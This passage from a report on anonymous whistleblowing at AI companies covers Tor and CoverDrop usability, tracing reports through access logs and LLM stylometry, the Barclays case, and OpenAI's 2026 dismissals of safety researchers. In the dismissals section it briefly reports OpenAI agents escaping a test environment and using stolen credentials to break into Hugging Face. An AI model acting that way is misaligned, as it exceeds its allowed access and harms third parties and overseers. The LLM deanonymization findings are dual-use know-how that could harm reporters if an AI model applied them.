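The best-known study is now mainly of historical interest. In *Why Johnny Can't Blow the Whistle*, Norcie, Blythe and colleagues (2014) asked 25 students to download Tor Browser, start it, and use it to fetch a new desktop background. They looked for "stop-points", where a user either cannot continue or continues without understanding what the software is doing. Sixteen students reported 41 problems in total, and the most common complaint was that the program took too long to start.

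Tor Browser was slow to start. A control panel appeared first and showed a connection to the Tor network, but the browser opened only later. Many students waited about 30 seconds, assumed all their internet traffic was now anonymous, and opened Firefox or Internet Explorer. Tor Browser had the same icon as Firefox at the time, so the two were easy to confuse. One student thought unzipping the download was enough. A whistleblower who made either mistake would have sent a report without Tor's protection while believing it was anonymous.

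The Tor Project then shortened the wait and gave the browser its own icon, and the researchers added pop-up messages explaining that delays were normal. In a second group of 27 students, nobody complained about the slow start or about mixing up the windows. Complaints about slow browsing fell only from 24% to 19%, too small a change to rule out chance, and 44% of the group objected to the pop-ups. A later version removed the control panel, so insiders today would not confuse it with the browser.

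The students had an easier task than an insider would. Most had heard of Tor, they had nothing to fear, and they could raise a hand for help. The counts may also miss the worst errors, because they include only the problems that students wrote down. A student who browsed without protection and never noticed would not have recorded it.

In a later study by Gallagher, Patil and colleagues (2018), 19 non-experts who used Tor Browser for their everyday browsing for a week ran into other difficulties, such as broken websites and delays. Someone who needs the browser only to submit a single form could put up with these. But they discourage routine use, so an insider may well be trying Tor Browser for the first time on the day they have something to report.

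Another error is typing an address ending in ".onion", which only Tor can open, into a normal browser. The browser may then ask the internet's ordinary directory servers where to find it, according to *How Do Tor Users Interact With Onion Services?* (2018). The page doesn't load, but the request carries the address outside Tor. On an office network, the employer might be able to see it.

In *Snitches Get Stitches* (2020), Ahmed-Rengers, Anderson and colleagues at Cambridge worked through SecureDrop step by step, looking for points where a newcomer would get stuck. They expected novices to have trouble installing Tor, opening the onion address and storing the passphrase safely, but this was their own judgement and they did not test it with users. They also found that news organisations' advice to sources focused on what makes a good tip and left out how to avoid catastrophic mistakes. Journalists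 struggle with these tools too. Edward Snowden, the contractor who exposed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency, first approached the journalist Glenn Greenwald. Greenwald found encrypted email too annoying to use, so Snowden had to go through another journalist, Laura Poitras.

Many AI engineers could install Tor in minutes, but lawyers, policy staff and contractors also see things worth reporting and may find it harder. Even technically skilled people can paste an address into the wrong window when they are frightened.

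Finally, the reporter has to keep the access code. If they write it down, someone else may find it, but a memorised code is easy to forget. If they lose it, the operator usually cannot send a replacement because it does not know who they are. They can file a second report, but the operator then has to work out whether it comes from the same person. Lost codes may explain why some of the anonymous reporters in NAVEX's data never came back, but the data cannot distinguish them from people who chose not to.

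### Hiding first contact among ordinary readers

First contact is the first message someone sends about a concern to anyone outside their own circle. When it goes to a journalist, it is often the least protected message. *CoverDrop* (Ahmed-Rengers, Vasile and colleagues, 2022) reports on two 2019 workshops with journalists and technical staff from British news organisations. The main finding was that sources had no secure way to start a conversation. They typically used an insecure route such as email or the telephone and moved to a safer one later, when a record of the contact already existed. Anyone watching could also infer from the move that the conversation had become important.

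The researchers also looked at the websites of 24 news organisations. Twelve offered some form of encrypted contact, but only three of those linked to it from the home page. They noted that mistakes are more likely when a source is doing something "for the first time in their life under great stress".

Tor does not fully solve the problem of first contact, because few people use it. The researchers imagined a leak that must have come from one of 67 civil servants. If investigators can monitor the network and see that only one of the 67 downloaded Tor, that person becomes the suspect. An AI company investigating a leak from a team of 67 could use its own network traffic in the same way.

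CoverDrop hides a source's messages in the traffic that ordinary readers of a news app produce anyway. Roth and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2013, using online advertisements that would make every reader's browser send back random data. *The Guardian* first deployed CoverDrop in April 2025 and, as the University of Cambridge announced, launched it publicly on 9 June under the name Secure Messaging.

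*CoverDrop White Paper* (Hugenroth, Cutler and colleagues, 2025) describes how the deployed version works. Every copy of the *Guardian* app sends small encrypted messages to the newspaper, whether or not its owner has anything to report. The app sends them after the reader closes it, with a random delay that averages about ten minutes. Nearly all of them are dummies with no content. When a source writes a real message, the app sends it in place of the next dummy. All the messages have the same length, so anyone monitoring the connection sees the same pattern from a source as from any other reader.

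Each real message has two layers of encryption. A server on the newspaper's premises removes the outer layer, discards the dummies and shuffles the real messages. The server cannot read the messages, because only the journalist's key opens the inner layer. It then adds new dummies so that every batch is the same size, and publishes the batch. The journalist's software downloads the whole batch and tries its key on every message, but the key opens only those meant for that journalist.

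Replies return in a similar way, with every reader's app downloading them in batches. Once a source enters a passphrase, their app can pick out the replies meant for them. The app also creates an encrypted storage file on every reader's phone, so finding the file on a seized phone does not show that the owner ever wrote to a journalist.

The source doesn't see most of this. Secure Messaging is in the app's main menu and needs no extra software such as Tor. The app generates a passphrase of three random words on iPhones and about half of Android phones, and five words on the rest. The source has to type the words back before continuing. A form then helps the source write the first message, because journalists had complained about vague ones such as "I know about a major corruption story".

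A source can still make mistakes they cannot undo. Anyone who forgets the passphrase loses access to the conversation. Starting a new session deletes the old messages, although the app clearly warns the source first. Messages also disappear after two weeks, so a source who checks too late may miss a reply.

The app also has limits. It relies on *The Guardian* not trying to unmask its sources. It offers little defence on a phone with spyware that records the screen, so it is risky to use on a phone that an insider's employer manages. It cannot send documents. Sources usually don't stay anonymous to the journalist for long, because the journalist has to check, for example, that they work where they say they do. As with Tor, the content of a message can still reveal who wrote it.

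Hugenroth and colleagues based the app's design partly on interviews with five *Guardian* reporters and editors, so it addresses mistakes that journalists had seen sources make. Only trials with would-be sources could show whether people under stress make fewer of those mistakes when they use the app.

### Preparing people in advance

Most guidance on anonymous reporting reaches people only after they go looking for it, when they may already have searched on the wrong device or told the wrong colleague. Training can reach them earlier. A company could give all employees and contractors a take-home card with the form's address when they join, and again when they leave. It could also use a single form for every kind of concern and sort the reports itself, so that nobody has to know which policy covers a missing test. To check whether the training worked, it could ask a random sample of staff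 to find the form and time them.

Drills would go further, because people have never practised the hardest steps. Everyone in the company could open the form on their own phone, send a message marked as practice, save the code, and log in the next day to read the reply. The Anthropic employee did half of such a drill alone in 2024, clicking through to the text box and stopping there to avoid filing a nuisance report. Even so, the employee found that the link name was hard to remember. A full drill would also show who loses the code overnight, while the loss is still harmless. If the operator doesn't know in advance which messages are practice, the drill can also serve as a test report to check how the operator behaves.

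A company-wide drill also helps hide real whistleblowers, much as CoverDrop does. If 5,000 people visit the reporting site in the same week, a record of one visit doesn't mark the visitor as a likely whistleblower. This protection fades after the drill, so the company would have to repeat it or give people other reasons to visit the site. AI companies do not appear to have published results from any such exercise, and the case for drills rests on reasoning and one employee's experience.

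Putting the tool inside an app that people already use helps them learn about it and saves them from installing anything new, but it matters who controls the app. A report button in Slack would be easy to find, but employees use Slack under their own names on a system their employer runs. The button should therefore only display a code to scan with a private phone. The *Guardian* app avoids this problem because AI companies don't control it. It also had more than five million installs on Android alone when Ahmed-Rengers and colleagues surveyed news organisations, so having it on a phone is unremarkable.

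The AI Office and AIWI have no app with that many readers for a source to hide among. CoverDrop is open source so that other news organisations can adopt it, and a regulator or nonprofit could ask one of them to include its inbox in their app alongside the newsroom's own.

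## Can an anonymous report be traced to its author?

An employer may be able to trace an anonymous report from its content, even if the reporting tool hides where it came from and does everything its operator promised. The employer may recognise the author's writing style, or may check its own records to see who knew the facts.

### Where identity can leak

Suppose an engineer reports that managers approved a release after the model failed a safety test, and attaches the test results. The engineer's identity could leak in five places.

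| Place | What could identify the author | What a reporting tool can do |
|---|---|---|
| Network | The network address and time of the visit | Conceal the address, or avoid recording it |
| Device | Monitoring software on a work laptop, or a name stored inside an attached file | Remove hidden details from attachments, but not stop the monitoring |
| Document access logs | The company's record of who opened or downloaded the test results | Nothing |
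| Content | Facts that few people knew | Warn the author before sending, and limit who reads the report |
| Writing style | Favourite words, punctuation and sentence patterns | Help the author reword the text |

OpenAI has promised that it cannot access identifying metadata, but this covers only the network and, at most, part of the device. Anthropic similarly told the Future of Life Institute that technical measures protect its anonymous reporters. Both promises could be true, and an engineer who reports test results could still be identified. The company's systems logged who opened those results before the engineer thought of reporting them, and a useful report has to include at least some of the facts in them, which the company could compare with its logs.

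In the part of its policy that applies to the European Union, OpenAI undertakes to share information that someone could use to deduce a reporter's identity only with authorised personnel, unless the reporter agrees to wider sharing or the law requires it. Those personnel could still work out who wrote a report from its content. When a report concerns AI safety, the compliance team reviews it with experts on the subject. An expert who knows the project well enough to judge a failed test may also remember who complained about it.

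Anthropic has the same problem. The employee who looked for the company's reporting form in 2024 acknowledged that Anthropic could do little beyond promising not to retaliate if only one person could have written a report.

### How many people could have written it?

An anonymity set is the group of people who could have written a report, as far as an investigator can tell. Its size is a better guide to the author's safety than the strength of the tool's encryption.

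At a company with 3,000 staff, an engineer's report might quote a document that 40 people opened and describe a meeting that 12 of those 40 attended. Those details narrow the possible authors from 3,000 to 12, so an investigator who knows nothing else has a 1 in 12 chance, or about 8%, of guessing the right person.

The 12 people are rarely equally likely to have written the report. Suppose one of them objected to the release during the meeting, and the investigator judges this person five times as likely to report as each of the other 11. The objector counts as 5 and the others as 1 each, for a total of 16. The estimate is therefore 5/16, or 31%, for the objector and 1/16, or 6%, for each of the others. In general, if one person in a group of n is k times as likely to report as each of the rest, the estimate for that person is k/(k + n − 1).

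The factor of five is the investigator's opinion, and the answer depends heavily on it. The estimate for the objector is 15% with a factor of two and 65% with a factor of twenty. The calculation also assumes that the author was in the room. If someone who attended described the meeting to a friend, the friend could have written the report without appearing on the list.

Even at 31%, the odds are more than two to one that the objector did not write the report. But a manager can act on a suspicion without proving it, so people who object openly may be suspected of writing reports that someone else wrote.

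OpenAI's policy makes this problem worse, probably by accident, because it encourages staff to discuss safety concerns at work and to escalate those that remain unresolved. An employee who follows this sensible advice will have objected under their own name before using the anonymous hotline.

Answering questions through the two-way inbox can also reduce the number of people who could have written the report. Suppose the operator asks which version of the model the engineer tested, and the engineer answers. If only three of the 12 tested that version and the objector is one of them, the estimated probability that the objector wrote the report rises from 31% to 5/7, or 71%. The question was reasonable, and the operator may not have meant to identify anyone, but the engineer cannot take the answer back.

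### Searching for leakers with ChatGPT

An employer with good search software can quickly list the people who had access to the information in a report. In February 2026, the technology news site The Information, citing one unnamed person, reported that OpenAI's security staff were using a custom version of ChatGPT to find the sources of leaks. According to The Decoder's summary, *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the security team gives the tool the text of a news article about the company. The tool, which can search internal documents and employees' Slack messages and email, looks for files or channels that contain the published information and shows who had access to them.

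This automates the narrowing from 3,000 people to 40 or 12. *To catch leakers, OpenAI security staff use a custom ChatGPT*, a summary of the same story in the newsletter Ben's Bites, adds that the tool compares articles with access logs. That would make it more precise, because logs can show who opened a file, not just who had permission to.

Such a tool has plenty of Slack messages to search. Former employees told Palazzolo (*The Enterprise Data War Hits OpenAI*) that everyone at the 3,000-person company constantly used Slack to discuss their work. But a search narrows the list of possible sources only if the information stayed within a small group. If someone posted the failed test in a channel with 900 members, the tool would return 900 names.

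It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and The Decoder's account includes no response from the company. AIWI cites the case as evidence that investigators can narrow the list of possible sources and sometimes identify one. The case supports only the first claim, since nobody has shown that the tool exposed a source.

The reported searches concerned news articles. There is no evidence that OpenAI has run a hotline report through the tool, although the same search would work on one. Staff have some reason to worry, because Security is one of the teams that may lead misconduct investigations under OpenAI's policy. The department that reportedly looks for leakers may therefore also read some hotline reports. OpenAI could address this worry by banning use of the tool to trace any Integrity Line report.

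In October 2026, Tom's Guide's *An OpenAI employee allegedly used AI to spy on his own company* reported that AI had helped to catch an engineer who allegedly planned a secret recording operation at OpenAI's headquarters. The engineer, who faces federal charges, is accused of spying rather than whistleblowing, and most companies would use every method they had to investigate such a case. Still, the case suggests that AI is becoming an ordinary part of internal investigations.

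### Recognising an author's writing

Investigators can also study the wording of a report to identify its author. Until recently this required a specialist and a good collection of writing samples, but language models can now sometimes identify the author of a single text.

*Frontier models need only one text* (Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 could identify who wrote a text from that text alone, with no web access, writing samples or list of candidates. The model correctly named the reviewer for 55% of 15,000 anonymous reviews written for ICML 2020, a leading machine-learning conference. Nobody had ever published the reviews or the reviewers' names. The model also identified the usernames behind 69% of comments by very active Reddit users.

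The conference result is more worrying for AI insiders, because many researchers at frontier AI companies review for ICML. Style alone may give away less than this result suggests, since a review also reveals which topics and papers its author cares about. But a report about a safety test would reveal some of the same interests.

The risk is much lower for people who have published little, such as a contractor who has never written in public, than for a researcher with thirty papers and a busy blog. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the writer of 92% of stories when it reported high familiarity with the writer, but of fewer than 2% of texts when it reported none. Insiders can therefore estimate their own risk by asking a model how familiar it is with their name, using one that their employer doesn't run.

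An employer has years of its employees' messages to compare with an anonymous report. *Assessing Deanonymization Risks with Stylometry-Assisted LLM Agent* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) measured how much an archive of known writing helps identify an author. The system tried to list 20 possible authors for each of 1,000 news articles. The list included the true author 1.2% of the time when the system relied on web search and the model's own knowledge, and 78.1% of the time when it had a database of other articles by known journalists. Being on the list is far from proof of authorship, but an investigator could compare the list with the document's access logs.

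Writing style becomes even more useful for identifying an author if the logs have already narrowed the possible authors to about a dozen people. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics*, a 2025 review, describes an experiment with ten possible authors and one writing sample from each. The method chose the right author about 85% of the time on film reviews and blog posts, compared with 10% for random guessing.

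Such tests are easier than a real investigation in that they compare similar kinds of text, such as two blog posts, whereas a company would have to compare a careful formal report with hurried Slack messages. Length also matters, and three sentences typed into a web form are much safer than a four-page memo. In *AuthBench* (2026), a benchmark that tests whether models can find texts by the same author, one model placed a correct match among its first five results 13.5% of the time for short documents and 54.3% of the time for the longest.

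Weak language models are bad at identifying an author when they have little information. *Author Representation Strategies for Zero-Shot Authorship Attribution* (Habib, Adewumi and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models by giving them a blog post and a list of author labels, but no samples of the authors' writing. The best model was right 43.3% of the time with three candidates and 8% with fifteen, barely better than chance. Results improved when the researchers added information about each author's style. This shows how much accuracy depends on having writing samples, and an employer has many from its own staff.

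Style evidence adds to what an investigator already suspects. In the earlier example, the estimated chance that the objector wrote the report was 31%. Suppose a comparison of writing styles also points to the objector, and that such a match is ten times as likely if the objector wrote the report as if someone else did. The objector's weight rises from 5 to 50 while the other 11 people still count as 1 each. The estimate becomes 50/61, or 82%, though neither clue would have been convincing alone.

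Rewording the report weakens this evidence. In *I Am No One*, Khan, He and colleagues (2026) used a language model to describe a writer's habits and then rewrite the text without them. This cut the scores of authorship-identification systems by 60–70% on blogs and reviews, and the text stayed readable. If rewording reduced the factor of ten in the example to two, the estimate for the objector would be 48% instead of 82%. But Desai and colleagues found that AI rewriting helps only partly against the newest models. The report's author also has to check that the model has not changed any facts, and choose the model with care, because an OpenAI employee who pasted a draft into ChatGPT would be giving it to their employer.

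### When the details identify the author

Rewording can't help if the report contains personal details. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether such details could identify 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked their accounts to their LinkedIn profiles. After removing names, links and other direct identifiers, they gave an AI agent a summary of what each person had written about their work, interests and life. The agent searched the web and correctly identified 226 of them, or 67%. When it named someone, it was right 90% of the time. Each search cost between $1 and $4.

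Being one of many candidates offered limited protection in a related test, in which the researchers matched LinkedIn profiles to forum accounts. With 1,000 possible accounts, their method found 68% of the matches while keeping nine in ten of its answers correct. With 89,000, it found 55%. Someone who mentions a former employer, a city and an unusual speciality can stand out among tens of thousands of people.

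These users were easier to find than a careful whistleblower would be, because they had written a great deal and had openly linked their accounts to their real names before the researchers removed the links. A more realistic test used transcripts that Anthropic had published after removing some identifying details. In them, scientists told an AI interviewer how they used AI in their research. The agent tried to identify 33 of the scientists and appeared to succeed with 9, although the researchers could not fully confirm the matches.

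Insiders can make a report harder to trace by deleting every detail that doesn't help someone investigate. For example, "In my eight years of testing models, first at a university and then here" adds nothing to a report about a failed test, but it could narrow the possible authors to one person.

### The Barclays letters

A company that can trace a report to its author may choose not to. A case from banking shows why employees find it hard to rely on that.

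In June 2016, a director of the British bank Barclays received an anonymous letter from someone who claimed to be a shareholder. It criticised the hiring of a senior employee and questioned the role of the chief executive, Jes Staley. Three days later, a Barclays office in New York received a similar letter, supposedly from a group of employees.

The *Final Notice* (2018) from the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises British banks, describes what happened next. On 28 June, Staley asked the bank's security team to find out who had written the shareholder's letter. The next day, senior colleagues told him not to, because the letter might count as whistleblowing, and he stopped. On 8 July, the compliance team told him that the allegations about the hiring process appeared unsubstantiated, which he took to mean that the letter no longer counted as whistleblowing. Three days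 later, he told the security team that he had clearance to continue, but he did not tell compliance.

The letter was sent by post, so it had no network address, but its envelope still carried metadata. Barclays staff learned through contacts in the United States when and where the postage was bought and its price. The security team then tried to get video footage of the purchase but failed, and Barclays never identified the author.

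The compliance team had given Staley the right advice and would have meant any promise to protect the author. Such a promise would not have helped, because as chief executive, he could give orders to the security team directly. The board did not find out until early 2017.

Barclays' policy also allowed the bank to identify an anonymous whistleblower if its specialists found that the allegations were false and malicious. Staley believed they were. People accused of something often believe this. OpenAI's policy withholds protection from anyone who knowingly makes a false report. The main text does not specify whether the company may try to identify an anonymous reporter it suspects of this.

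The PRA set Staley's fine at 10% of his annual pay of about £4.6 million, then took off 30% because he settled early, which left £321,230. According to the FCA, Britain's financial conduct regulator, its fine and the PRA's totaled £642,430, or about 14% of a year's pay. Barclays also made what it called a "very significant adjustment" to his pay, Central Banking reported in *UK regulators fine Barclays chief for whistleblowing failure*.

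In December 2018, New York's financial regulator fined Barclays $15 million (Bloomberg Law, *Barclays Fined by New York After CEO Tried to Find Whistleblower*, 2018). The regulator's head, Maria Vullo, said Staley, the bank's CEO, had created an atmosphere in which employees might doubt that it was safe to raise concerns (quoted in City AM, *Barclays fined $15m by US authorities over whistleblower unmasking scandal*).

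The most useful penalty may have been a reporting duty. Until the end of 2020, Barclays had to tell the British regulators every year about any attempt it had made to identify an anonymous whistleblower. This matters because whistleblowers have no way of knowing that someone is looking for them. The Bank of England described the requirements as the first of their kind for a regulated firm. New York also demanded a report on attempts to identify whistleblowers, according to the law firm Orrick (2018).

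These regulators punished a failed attempt, which should discourage others in finance. But their authority to do so came from supervising banks, and it does not extend to the head of an AI company that is not a financial firm.

### Making a report harder to trace

Insiders can enlarge the anonymity set by leaving out details. If the engineer does not mention the meeting, the possible authors are the 40 people who opened the document. If the investigator considers the objector five times as likely as anyone else, the estimated chance that the objector wrote the report falls from 31% to 11% (5/44).

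Leaving out the meeting may remove the best evidence that managers knew about the failed test. The report would then describe a bad result but not a decision to ignore it, and a vague report may not be pursued. The engineer can partly make up for this by telling the operator where to look. If the engineer asks for every test of the released model to be compared with the company's own safety rules, a competent investigator would find the document, and perhaps the minutes of the meeting. The most revealing facts would then come from the investigation. This works only if the operator is willing to do the extra work.

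Waiting can also help, because more people learn about most things over time. If 200 people have opened the document a month later, and the report still leaves out the meeting, the estimate for the objector is 5/204, or about 2.5%. A delay also weakens the link between opening a file and the report arriving. But it doesn't help with facts that only the group of 12 ever learns, and it may make the report useless, as a month's delay would if the engineer wanted to stop a release planned for Friday. Delay suits concerns about a lasting practice, such as a company that repeatedly shortens its tests.

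Wider access to documents protects the author without removing details from the report or holding it back. Suppose the company sends its safety test results to all 3,000 employees and half of them read the message. A report based on those results could come from any of 1,500 people, and the estimated probability that the objector wrote it falls to about 0.3%. Giving employees permission to open the file would not be enough, because the access logs would still show that only 40 people had opened it. The company has to give people a reason to read it, for example by discussing the results at a staff meeting.

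An insider can't arrange alone for many colleagues to have access to the same document, and such wide access makes the company somewhat less secure. Five people told Reuters that OpenAI staff had raised concerns about its security practices since before the launch of ChatGPT in 2022, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years, sources say* (2026). The concerns covered access to code, research documents and internal tools, according to Radar Digital's summary of the investigation, *OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI disputes the criticism and says it protects its sensitive systems. A company that responds to such warnings by letting fewer people see each document makes theft harder but also makes its whistleblowers easier to identify.

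Companies can avoid part of this conflict by sharing test results and release decisions with all staff while restricting access to the models and code. A thief would gain much less from learning that a model failed a test than from obtaining the model or its code. Some results are too dangerous to share in full, such as detailed answers about making biological weapons. For those, the company could circulate a summary of which tests it ran, whether the model passed, and who approved the release. An employee who noticed that a required test was missing from the summary could then report it as one of thousands of readers. A report based on the full answers would still narrow the suspects to the few people who had seen them.

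## What happens to insiders who are identified?

An insider considering an anonymous report has to judge how likely the company is to identify them and what it would do next. Suppose an engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the company works out who wrote the report and a 50% chance that it then fires them, which would mean losing $2 million in shares. The expected loss is 0.1 × 0.5 × $2 million, or $100,000. These numbers are hypothetical and few people would calculate this explicitly, but halving either probability halves the expected loss. A believable promise not to punish people can therefore encourage reports as much as better encryption can.

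### What an insider can lose

AI companies often pay staff partly in shares that vest, or become the employee's own, over several years. Employees who lose their jobs forfeit any shares that have not yet vested. Even vested shares in a private company are hard to sell unless the company arranges a sale, so former employees still depend on its goodwill.

Foreign employees who are dismissed can also lose the right to stay in the country. In the United States, a worker on an H-1B visa generally has up to 60 days after the job ends to find another sponsor, change status or leave.

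The field is also small. OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in October 2026. One had worked at Anthropic, one had led a team at the UK government's AI Security Institute, and one had helped found Apollo Research, which studies misaligned AI. A bad reference could reach most of the people who might hire them next. But those people may also know a researcher's work well enough to doubt the company's account.

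Insiders also learn from what happens to colleagues. OpenAI fired the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026). Sayidali and colleagues write that in January 2026 the company dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. OpenAI said her departure had nothing to do with those concerns and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies.

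Most colleagues cannot tell who is right in such cases, and the uncertainty can deter them from reporting even if OpenAI had good reasons each time. But these cases all come from one company that the press watches closely, so they do not show how common retaliation is in the industry. The rate of 57% to 67% that Beri and Baker found does not show this either, because it is based mostly on famous whistleblowers in other fields.

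### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements with very broad secrecy and non-disparagement terms. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) explains that the terms would have stopped people from criticising the company indefinitely, even using facts that were already public. Anyone who refused stood to lose their vested equity. Employers often offer departing staff extra money for their silence, but OpenAI was threatening to take back pay that people had already earned.

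Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million by refusing to sign OpenAI's agreement, and he could not have known that the company would back down. After the agreements became public, OpenAI apologised, promised not to enforce the terms and said it would leave them out of future contracts.

An anonymous channel would not have spared him this choice, because OpenAI asked departing employees to sign whether or not it suspected them of anything. A person who signed and later sent an anonymous warning could have lost their shares if they were identified.

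Lawyers for some employees wrote to the SEC to argue that the agreements broke its rules, according to *How to design AI whistleblower legislation*, a guide from the Institute for Law & AI. Whistleblower Network News' *Following Whistleblower Disclosure, Senators Demand Answers from OpenAI* describes the people behind what appears to be the same complaint as anonymous. This is one of the few known cases in which anonymous AI insiders went to a public authority.

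Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024) reported that OpenAI responded to the June 2024 open letter partly by pointing to its anonymous hotline. Employees had learned only a few weeks earlier about the exit agreements the company had been asking leavers to sign, so they had little reason to rely on its other promises.

OpenAI's apology did not change the law that had allowed it to propose such terms. Bullock and Arnold think a court might refuse to enforce them against a genuine whistleblower, but fear of being sued can silence even people who would probably win.

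### The dismissals of autumn 2026

In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI brought in METR to investigate. On 1 October, OpenAI dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak had been METR's technical contact, Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Wang was a programme manager on the safety team.

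OpenAI says all three broke its rules on information. Its first statement said an investigation had confirmed that they "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* (2026)). A week later, it called the investigation thorough and its policies clear (CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026)). It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work required a high degree of trust (ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026)). OpenAI also told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct with several violations. It did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident, and it has not disclosed what the violations were.

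The researchers reject this. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote that they did not believe they had gone beyond their jobs in dealing with outsiders. Korbak says OpenAI's stated reason, given only orally, was how he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. Balesni had been working on commitments between companies to keep AI systems' written reasoning open to monitoring. According to the letter, he discussed this work with executives and board members and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. The company had given her that access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked. She opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

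Press reports add details that OpenAI has not publicly confirmed. According to Free Press Journal, which summarises the *Wall Street Journal*, the investigation followed a September article about the design of OpenAI's Astra model. The company suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Security staff asked them to unlock their personal phones and then to show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that some of these chats had disappearing messages turned on. The researchers deny being the source of the article or ever giving confidential information to anyone outside the company.

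Much of the dispute depends on how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls them clear, but the letter describes an unprecedented investigation, with internal policies still in development. If a written policy covered what Korbak could discuss with METR, OpenAI could publish it and explain where he departed from it. Without such a policy, his dismissal would be harder to justify. Wang's case centers on an email account, so the rules may have been clearer for some of the three than for others.

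Twenty Democratic members of the House of Representatives asked OpenAI on 29 October what the researchers had shared, with whom, and why that was grounds for dismissal. They also wanted Sam Altman, the chief executive, to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information.

### Why the dismissals may affect trust in a hotline

The three people dismissed had dealt with outsiders under their own names, not through an anonymous tool, and neither side's public account mentions a report to the Integrity Line. But colleagues may still draw conclusions from the dismissals about what the company would do to someone who used the line.

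The reported phone checks matter most because they undermine guidance that tells whistleblowers to use a personal device. A personal device protects people from monitoring software on a work laptop, but it does much less for an employee whose employer asks to see the phone, since refusing may look like an admission. An employer could easily spot Tor Browser or a saved access code, and could see that someone had turned on disappearing messages even if the messages were gone. The *Guardian* app reveals less because every reader's copy contains the same kind of encrypted file.

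In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (2026), Karl Koch of AIWI and two co-authors note that Altman called "employee-like access" for independent evaluators a great idea on 12 September. Less than three weeks later, OpenAI dismissed its contact for one of those evaluators. Koch's organisation runs an independent channel, so he has an interest in the argument that companies cannot police themselves. A company could also support outside access and still punish an employee who shares more than the arrangement allows. Staff can tell whether this is what happened only if they know what the arrangement allows, which Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out.

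The letter warns that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. That could lead more people to use the hotline, because those who no longer feel safe raising a concern openly may prefer to do it anonymously. Or they may not trust the company to protect them online any more than they trust it in meetings. OpenAI could check by comparing the number of reports, and the share that were anonymous, before and after October.

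### What the law protects

No general federal law in the United States protects private-sector whistleblowers. LawAI describes a patchwork of state laws and of federal statutes for particular industries, such as railways and food. AI has no such statute, so most AI insiders' legal protection depends on the state they work in.

In California, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code protects employees who report a violation of any law to a government agency or inside the company. SB 53, in force since January 2026, also protects reports of catastrophic risk, which Sayidali and colleagues summarise as more than 50 deaths or injuries or $1 billion in damage. An early draft would have covered contractors, but the final act covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer in another role who finds a falsified test result may not qualify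 for SB 53's protection.

That engineer may still be protected by section 1102.5, which covers any employee who reports a violation of the law. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and allows the state to fine them for not following it, so skipping a test that the framework requires may break state law.

This gives Anthropic's staff another reason to care which of the company's two sets of rules required a missing test. Breaching the framework Anthropic uses to comply with SB 53 is a legal matter, which may not be true of breaching only the voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic's policy treats internal reports about the Responsible Scaling Policy as legally protected too, but AIWI could not tell which law the policy was relying on.

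New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a detailed summary of the amended act by the law firm Wiley, lists no protection for employees and says individuals cannot sue under the act. Only the state can penalise a developer, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The act may still help whistleblowers indirectly, because it creates legal duties that a company can breach. Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, names section 740 of the New York Labor Law as a basis for retaliation claims. Section 740 covers reports of lawbreaking and of substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety. An employee generally has to make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before going to a public body, with exceptions such as imminent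 danger.

In the European Union, the Whistleblower Directive's protection against retaliation was due to extend to reports about the AI Act on 2 August 2026, according to Law Society Gazette's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* (2025). Some AI reports were already protected, such as those about product safety or personal data. The Directive protects people who report anonymously and are later identified by their employer, and it makes the employer prove that any punishment had another cause. It works through each member state's own law, so the details vary by country, and the extension is too recent to have been tested much in court. The Directive does little for an engineer who works in San Francisco for an American company.

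Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in the US Congress in May 2025, with support from both parties. In June 2026, he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass in some form. The amendment would also cover contractors. Both were still proposals when Sayidali and colleagues wrote in August 2026.

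All these laws apply after the employer has retaliated. A dismissed employee can sue or complain to an agency, and may win money or the job back. The employee usually has to show that the employer knew or suspected who had reported, which is harder after an anonymous report because the company can say it didn't know. In California, once an employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the employer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

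### Dangers that break no law

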